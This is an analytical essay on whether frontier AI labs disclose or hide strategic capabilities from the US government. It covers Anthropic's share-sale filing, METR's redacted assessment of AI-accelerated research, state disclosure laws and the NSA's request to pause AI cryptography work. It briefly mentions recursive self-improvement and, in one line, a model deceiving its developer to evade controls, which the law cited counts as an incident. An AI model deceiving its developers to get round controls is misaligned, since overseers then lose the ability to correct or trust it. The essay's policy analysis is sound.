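Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on October 26, is one of the few documents in which a frontier lab has had to state what it fears. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks, alongside the fight with the Pentagon.

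Two weeks later, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the filing "may be missing" the risk that the government would try to seize control of the company. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic mentioned nationalization in general but not the cheap seizure of control that Porcaro had in mind. There is no similar confirmation that the filing names forced equity stakes or the Defense Production Act. It would be surprising if Anthropic had left them out, since Trump had named the company as a candidate for a stake and the Pentagon had threatened to use the act against it.

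A company's lawyers tend to list even remote risks, because shareholders can sue over a serious one that it failed to mention. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks it likely. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more revealing passage, in which Anthropic warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is close to Sacks's argument. Anthropic knew that its warnings could hurt it politically, but it still wrote in the same filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

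Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger considerably. He thinks Anthropic mentions the risk to humanity only briefly because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. She is comparing Anthropic with other companies, and Mowshowitz with what he believes about AI. If he is right about the tone, the most likely reason is that Anthropic was selling shares. Officials could read about the danger in Amodei's essays, so a milder prospectus would hide little from them.

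### Buying control without buying the company

Porcaro's worry comes from the way Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership. A company set up by the founders owns a special share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust holds another class of stock that lets it choose a majority of the board. Neither holding includes a claim on Anthropic's profits, so a government that took both could run the company while ordinary investors kept their shares.

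In an ordinary company with one class of stock, taking control means paying for a majority of the shares. At Anthropic's target valuation, 51% would cost more than $700 billion. Porcaro thinks a court might set a far lower price for the two special holdings, because they carry no economic rights. OpenAI has a similar weakness, since a nonprofit with 26% of its stock appoints the whole board.

Porcaro admits that a seizure of this kind would be novel and is unlikely soon. The president would probably need approval from Congress, judges might be skeptical, and engineers could leave. Investors would also argue that the government had damaged their property by taking over its management. Still, a takeover is more likely if it costs the government less, and the founders, who also decide how much to tell the government, would lose the most.

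## What labs disclosed and withheld about AI speeding up AI research

Frontier labs increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and train new models. If better models speed up research, and that research produces better models sooner, one lab could pull far ahead of its competitors within months. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. This could give a lab more power than any other capability, and it is among the easiest to hide.

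### Why this is the hardest test

Customers and outside testers soon find out what a released model can do, but they can't tell from it how fast the lab is building the next one. The best evidence of that is the company's internal data, such as test scores for unreleased models and records of how staff use them. Even specialists guess badly without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30% this year. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, then looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

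Automated research also gives a lab more reason to fear a government takeover than most other capabilities do, because the threat of staff quitting protects the lab less once research is automated. The June executive order would not reveal this capability, since its threshold covers only hacking.

In the original example, hiding cost a lab $25 billion, but a lab that keeps a model for its own research may have no sales to lose. Suppose it gives up nothing by hiding and has only a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost it $50 billion (the figures are again invented). The expected cost of hiding is then $5 billion. Under the earlier decision rule, hiding becomes worthwhile once the chance of a takeover reaches about 3.7%, down from 10.3%.

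### What the labs volunteered

Anthropic published a good deal about AI speeding up AI research in 2026, with no obvious legal duty to do so. In June, its *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and that it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

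Code output is a poor measure of research output, since researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for training runs to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code implied. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied standard economic models, and concluded that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagreed, so even experts could not agree from Anthropic's figure on how much research output had grown.

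OpenAI told the White House about its next models before it told the public. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Sam Altman used his late July meetings with the administration mainly to preview Astra, an unreleased model family. This disclosure was selective, although OpenAI also announced that an internal version of Astra had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. It is unclear whether Altman told officials how much Astra was speeding up OpenAI's own research. Later that summer, OpenAI said publicly that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

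Altman also talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development. He wanted the government to hold them and decide when to use them. A lab leader who was mainly worried about state control would be unlikely to suggest this. But the proposal also made commercial sense, because a slowdown that applied to every lab would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

Employees went further in "Pacing the Frontier", a petition dated July 28. More than 1,200 people at frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI researchers helped write it. One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His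 colleague Alex Zhao compared it to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

The petition makes successful concealment look less likely, because a lab that wanted to hide a sudden acceleration would have to rely on the silence of employees who had already asked the government to intervene. The petition did not persuade the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't.

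The common weakness of these disclosures is that the labs chose what to include. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. An auditor could ask about things that a company would rather leave out of an essay or a White House meeting, though OpenAI may have had good objections to those bills.

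### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let outside reviewers from METR, equal to about two and a half full-time people, work there from August 12 to October 29 and hold about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. It could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

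The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date on which most employees got access. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out an argument that the public models alone would allow, that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

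| What METR looked at | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. Progress on open-ended work, such as choosing which experiments to run, could be slower.

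METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this figure little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

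The evidence is good enough to believe that Anthropic's progress sped up considerably, but not to say exactly how much. The assessment also covered only one company. Anthropic drew complaints about redactions partly because it had allowed the investigation that produced the redacted material.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to describe the redactions that mattered, but some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. As a result, readers have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

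The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. A government deciding whether to intervene would especially want this analysis. Officials can read in the public version that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before, but they can't judge from it whether the pace is likely to double again.

According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could show other labs how to go faster.

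The pattern of redactions mostly fits that explanation. Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion but removed details of how its own research worked. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact another METR review, which covered the danger of its models acting against their instructions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. This comparison has limited value because that review was fairly brief and relied only on a report Anthropic had already written, so it probably contained much less that a competitor could use.

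### The August risk report

The wording of Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from that August, is harder to explain by a fear of competitors. In it, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

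METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

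This is the clearest documented case in 2026 of a lab sounding more certain about this capability in public than in private. The case was mild because the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate and left out only the doubt. Still, competitors would have learned almost nothing from reading that the figure might be above two. Anthropic may have reported its central estimate in good faith. It may also have been reluctant to announce that it might have crossed its own threshold while it was preparing to sell shares. It may have feared how officials would react, but no public evidence favors this explanation over the others.

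Part of the problem may have been poor measurement. A company that does not know how much AI is speeding up its research can mislead officials without trying to hide anything. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the February edition of the risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

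### The threshold in the securities filing

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to precautions as its models improve. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarizes it as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than, for instance, more computing power.

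In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10 Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had crossed the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

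Under the policy, a lab can meet the threshold by expecting the acceleration as well as by observing it, so Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without conceding that METR was right about the July models. But a lab trying to hide the acceleration from the government would not have put this in a public securities filing. Anthropic disclosed this conclusion while it was still withholding most of METR's best evidence.

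### Who has seen the unredacted evidence

Anthropic's redactions can't show that it was hiding its progress from the state until it is clear whether it gave US officials what it kept from competitors. There is no public evidence that the government has the unredacted material, or that it asked for the material and Anthropic refused. Officials could have seen the underlying data in confidential briefings without anyone outside knowing.

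The only documented refusal to a public body occurred in Britain. On November 27 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could keep the report from the public and still share it confidentially with Parliament, and asked for a copy by December 11.

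If Anthropic worries only that competitors will learn its methods, an offer of confidentiality should make it easier to persuade, though it could reasonably doubt that a committee of legislators would keep the secret. The British Parliament also can't nationalize an American company, so even a second refusal would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic fears a takeover by the US government.

US officials can demand the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation in 2026 that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. On October 26 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Because METR is also under investigation, the FTC could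 in principle seek the unredacted report from either Anthropic or METR. Congress can also issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A lab that expects a subpoena has less to gain from hiding evidence, since destroying it or lying about it would be a crime.

### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring labs to report on models they use only internally. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must each publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

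A lab could obey all this without reporting that its research had doubled in speed. The law defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Faster research counts only if it leads to such a risk, and the lab is the first to judge whether it does. The law requires a public report on a new model only when outsiders can use it. A lab may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

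SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August wording would probably not have broken that rule, because the wording concerned the speed of research and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low.

Labs must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It also requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and its treatment of internal use largely follows California's. The shorter deadline would not reveal a steady acceleration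 in research, because research can speed up without a safety incident.

### Whistleblowers and investors

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The largest labs must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A researcher who trains models and knows only that progress has become much faster could fall outside this protection. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but it may not help that researcher, because keeping quiet about fast research is generally legal. New York's act adds no comparable whistleblower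 protection.

These gaps matter because researchers who were worried about ongoing work told Harris and Harris that their employers kept them from talking to officials. Protection limited to safety staff and catastrophic risks would not cover many such conversations, so employees would have them at their own risk.

Securities law applies to more employees and more kinds of information. A company selling shares must not omit a fact if the omission would mislead investors. Federal rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. That may be one reason Anthropic replaced "may imminently meet" so soon after METR published its findings, although the company could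 also have changed its assessment.

Investors need to know how fast a lab is advancing only to the extent that it affects the value of their shares, and they don't need to know its methods. A private lab has no duty to publish even that much, though it can't defraud its investors. Google DeepMind's parent company is publicly traded, but its size could make it easier for its lawyers to decide that a faster research team isn't important enough to mention.

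## Cryptography discoveries and the NSA's request to pause

In 2026 the leading labs found that their unreleased models were becoming good at finding weaknesses in encryption, which keeps bank logins, private messages and military communications secret. They told the US government. The NSA, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, then asked the labs to pause the research.

### From private reports to a public warning

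*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The labs had not broken widely used encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause, and the matter stayed secret for months.

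That July, Anthropic was still publishing some of its code-breaking results. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes one attack on a test version of a proposed scheme and another on a weakened form of a standard cipher. The first attack worried the blogger because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. If that is typical, another lab with a comparable model could make similar discoveries without stealing anything.

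On December 2 the NSA told operators of systems that hold classified information to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a calmer joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and they praised the government's partnership with the labs.

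Officials did not name the affected encryption. Their guidance was mainly for the government's most sensitive networks and its contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), so everyone else had to guess how serious the risk was. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reported that eight companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster transition. An academic cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

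On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as part of an effort with the administration to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly reported" them to the government. They had also consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. But they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

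### The secret findings and the published papers

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that these papers did not cause the alarm, although many people assumed they had. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to encryption in use, and the government was worried about findings that the labs had disclosed privately. The joint statement confirms that the papers and the warning are unrelated.

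The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, added to the confusion on December 3 by announcing that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, points out that NIST seems to have been discussing only the published papers. He also understands that the people who know about the secret findings have had to promise not to talk about them.

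Anthropic therefore published only the mathematics that did not endanger current systems. That choice fits a fear of misuse better than a fear of the state, because the government received the results that might be dangerous.

### Who paused, and when

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the first detailed account of the request, which *The New York Times* published on December 3. According to that account, the NSA asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. On December 6, Reuters cited two anonymous sources in reporting that the NSA had also asked Google. Geo News carried the Reuters story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The accounts differ on the details.

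| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal, on the *Times* report | Asked to pause in recent weeks | Asked to pause in recent weeks | Not mentioned |
| Geo News, carrying Reuters | Holding pattern since October | Paused, with no month given | Near standstill in November |
| Wheatley, summarizing Reuters | October | November | November |
| VandeHei | Asked to pause, unclear whether it did | Asked to pause, unclear whether it did | Asked to pause, unclear whether it did |
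| Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI | Access restricted, no pause announced | Access restricted, no pause announced | Not a party |

Only one of Reuters' two sources gave the October date for Anthropic. Wheatley's November date for OpenAI has even weaker support, because Reuters gives no month for OpenAI, and Wheatley also writes that the order to stop came only in the week of the public warning.

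In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies that had paused willingly would be unlikely to cite that argument. Geo News describes the statement as a hint of tension behind the scenes. When Reuters asked about the pause, OpenAI referred it to the statement, and Anthropic and Google did not reply.

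All three companies most likely stopped or sharply reduced this work, at different times and perhaps to different degrees. "Pause" could mean that nobody works on the problem, or that a small team continues under NSA supervision. Anthropic's November 30 papers don't settle the matter, since researchers could have finished them before October and a request to stop research wouldn't necessarily forbid publication.

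### The restrictions the NSA is considering

The NSA has sent the companies proposed rules that go well beyond a pause, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see any significant code-breaking discovery first, and labs would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding, who would enforce them or how many companies they would cover.

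The companies already partly accepted the limit on customers when they promised, in the joint statement, more safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Giving the NSA a first look would also change little at labs that already report their discoveries, except that they could no longer choose when to report. A mild precedent is a 1981 recommendation by an American Council on Education panel that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their cryptography papers before publishing them.

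Clearances would be a much bigger change. The government normally requires them from people who handle its secrets, but these researchers would be producing the secrets, on their employers' computers. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so labs would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or take them off the work. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research. The secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 worked similarly.

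Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA was "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research" and that this would fail, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs but eventually dropped most of those limits.

Government officials would decide who could work on a subject and who saw the results. This would be a soft nationalization of one research field, though the government would not own any part of a lab.

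Soghoian's objection is persuasive if the NSA hopes to keep other countries from ever discovering the same weaknesses, but less so if it wants to prevent theft during the next few months. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried about theft, and a spy can't steal an attack that a lab hasn't developed. But some estimates in the Reuters story put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027. Most organizations will probably take longer. A pause could therefore protect against theft for the whole transition and still leave much of the internet exposed to independent discovery.

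Critics also distrust the NSA because it spies as well as protects. Wheatley reports that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders can't tell which role is guiding the agency's decisions. In his own post, Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, the labs' research threatened a source of intelligence that a pause would help preserve. There is no public evidence of this, and the NSA's warning is some evidence against it, because an agency that wanted to keep using a weakness would have little reason to urge everyone to switch to encryption without it.

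### The NSA's checks on unreleased models

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" in what amounts to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name any models or companies, and he doesn't know why officials keep the system quiet.

If VandeHei is right, the government's power over releases has grown well beyond the voluntary testing in President Trump's June executive order. The administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which might explain part of his report. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and he describes models the public never saw. He gives no details, so "rejected" could mean anything from a firm refusal to advice that a lab chose to follow.

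A private rejection may harm a lab less than Anthropic's public one did. The lab loses sales, but no customer's work is interrupted and investors don't panic, so some executives may prefer the secret system. The system is worse for labs outside it, because they can't learn which models officials turned down or why. A lab deciding whether to disclose a capability needs to know how the government treated the last lab that did, and most of that information may now be classified.

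Secrecy also makes it harder to hold officials to account. In *Locked Down*, an August essay, Leicht argued that power over AI security should be divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside groups. The reported arrangement instead concentrates power, although CAISI, a civilian office, at least heard from the labs.

VandeHei suggests that relying on the NSA is practical because no other federal agency has the skill and staff both to test the best models and to handle an encryption crisis. He also thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead the administration's new AI task force.

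### Why this is the closest test of the question

Using models that nobody outside could use, the labs had found cryptographic weaknesses of great value to an intelligence agency. No law clearly required them to report the weaknesses. If fear of state control were their strongest motive, they could have kept quiet, at least for a while. Anthropic reported the weaknesses even though it had particular reason to hesitate, because it was still fighting the NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, in court.

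The government has confirmed that companies came forward in the cryptography case and that it learned something it considered important. Earlier cases were less clear. Anthropic told officials about its Mythos model, but it planned to sell a version, so the public would soon have seen what the model could do. It is not publicly known whether officials have received the evidence on automated research that Anthropic withheld from the public.

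Even so, this capability was easier to disclose than some others. Two labs found weaknesses separately and a third was making progress, so each could expect officials to hear about the problem from a competitor. Hiding it would also have protected little revenue, because no lab could openly sell attacks on the encryption its own customers use. The labs rely on encryption too, so a lab that kept a weakness secret would have left its own systems exposed to anyone else who found it. If told, the government could help persuade the rest of the world to switch encryption.

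A lab would have more reason to hide a method that made its own research much faster than to hide a cryptography discovery, because the method would be worth a great deal of money and keeping it secret would not leave the lab's systems open to attack. The labs' candor about cryptography is therefore good evidence that they don't hide every strategic capability from the state, but weaker evidence that they would disclose faster research, the capability they would most like to keep.

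### Whether cooperation worked

VandeHei calls the joint effort "smart, proactive thinking", and much of the record supports him. The findings stayed private for months. Officials consulted the companies on what to announce and publicly credited them with responsible disclosure. The NSA published its warning sooner than the companies expected, and all three welcomed its specific guidance. After the December 5 statement, which the White House shared online, Clayton wrote that cooperation with the labs was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security."

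Sam Altman was also content with the result, at least in public. On a December 6 podcast, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", Geo News reports. The NSA was considering new rules for his company at the time, so he had reason to sound cooperative, though his view is consistent with his earlier support for a large government role in AI. He also described encryption as something of a special case, which suggests he would not give officials the same power over every field.

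More of the secret leaked than this account implies. By early December, *The Information*, the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times* had reported parts of the story, and outside experts were publishing guesses about which encryption was affected. Foreign governments now know that AI found something worth hiding. The silence of American journals was enough to alert Georgy Flyorov in 1942, and a public warning is a much clearer clue. The warning was still justified, because people won't know to replace weak encryption unless someone tells them.

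### Whether the government penalized disclosure

Researchers at the labs have reason to be less pleased. After reporting their findings, they had to stop working on what had suddenly become the most important subject in their field. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and compared this with China's estimated 90-day lag. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because only cryptography research stopped while Anthropic kept developing and selling its models. But a few specialists may have lost the chance to publish the best work of their careers, and the foreigners among them could lose the work altogether.

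The burden also fell on the companies that had come forward. Nobody has reported a similar pause at other American labs, and the NSA has no authority over Chinese ones. In August, Leicht noted that the worst AI risks seemed to come from the most safety-conscious organizations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and attributed this to their having the most powerful models first. Officials who respond to the dangers they can see will restrict those companies first.

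"Penalized" still overstates what happened up to December 6. The government imposed no fine, took no shares, and withdrew no product over these findings. It seems to have acted because the research was dangerous, and would presumably have asked for the same pause if a spy had revealed the work. A lab may not care about the government's motive, since its researchers have to stop either way, but the motive helps predict what officials would do if they caught a lab hiding such work. They would have the same reason to stop the research and an additional reason to distrust the company.

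So far the cooperative reading fits the evidence better, but the proposed clearances could change that. A two-month pause is a small sacrifice for a say in how the government handles a crisis. Permanent rules on who may study a subject would be a much larger one, and every lab would know that the rules followed from voluntary reports.

### What a lab might do before its next discovery

A lab that makes another discovery of this kind would probably still tell the government. Under the decision rule described earlier, a pause in one field is too small a loss to justify a serious risk of being caught hiding the discovery, and other labs are likely to make the same discovery soon. The case gives labs more reason to change when they report and what they look for.

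The simplest change would be for labs to report discoveries later. If officials are likely to stop a project once they hear about it, researchers have a reason to finish it first, and they can interpret "promptly" loosely when no outsider knows the date of the discovery. A strict first-look rule would be meant to prevent this, but the NSA would need access to a lab's internal records to know when a promising result became a significant finding. That access would also expose much of the lab's other work.

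Researchers who fear that the NSA will classify their work might publish it before telling anyone. This would be reckless if the work revealed a weakness in a system that people use every day, but it would be tempting for more theoretical results, whose importance is harder to judge. The NSA could then lose the chance to see the work it wanted to review before publication.

A lab could also stop looking for cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. If each discovery brings more restrictions, a company may decide to test less so that it has less to report or hide. Testing less would be legal, inexpensive and very hard to detect. It would also leave the weaknesses for someone else to find, perhaps in a country whose labs don't report to the NSA.

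Officials could reduce these incentives by making the consequences of disclosure more predictable. They could set an end date for each pause and let the researchers who made a discovery keep working on it, including those who aren't US citizens. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST, not the NSA, speaking for the government. Full openness would be dangerous while vulnerable systems are in use, but briefing more experts under temporary secrecy would give the labs someone other than the NSA to judge whether a restriction was still necessary.
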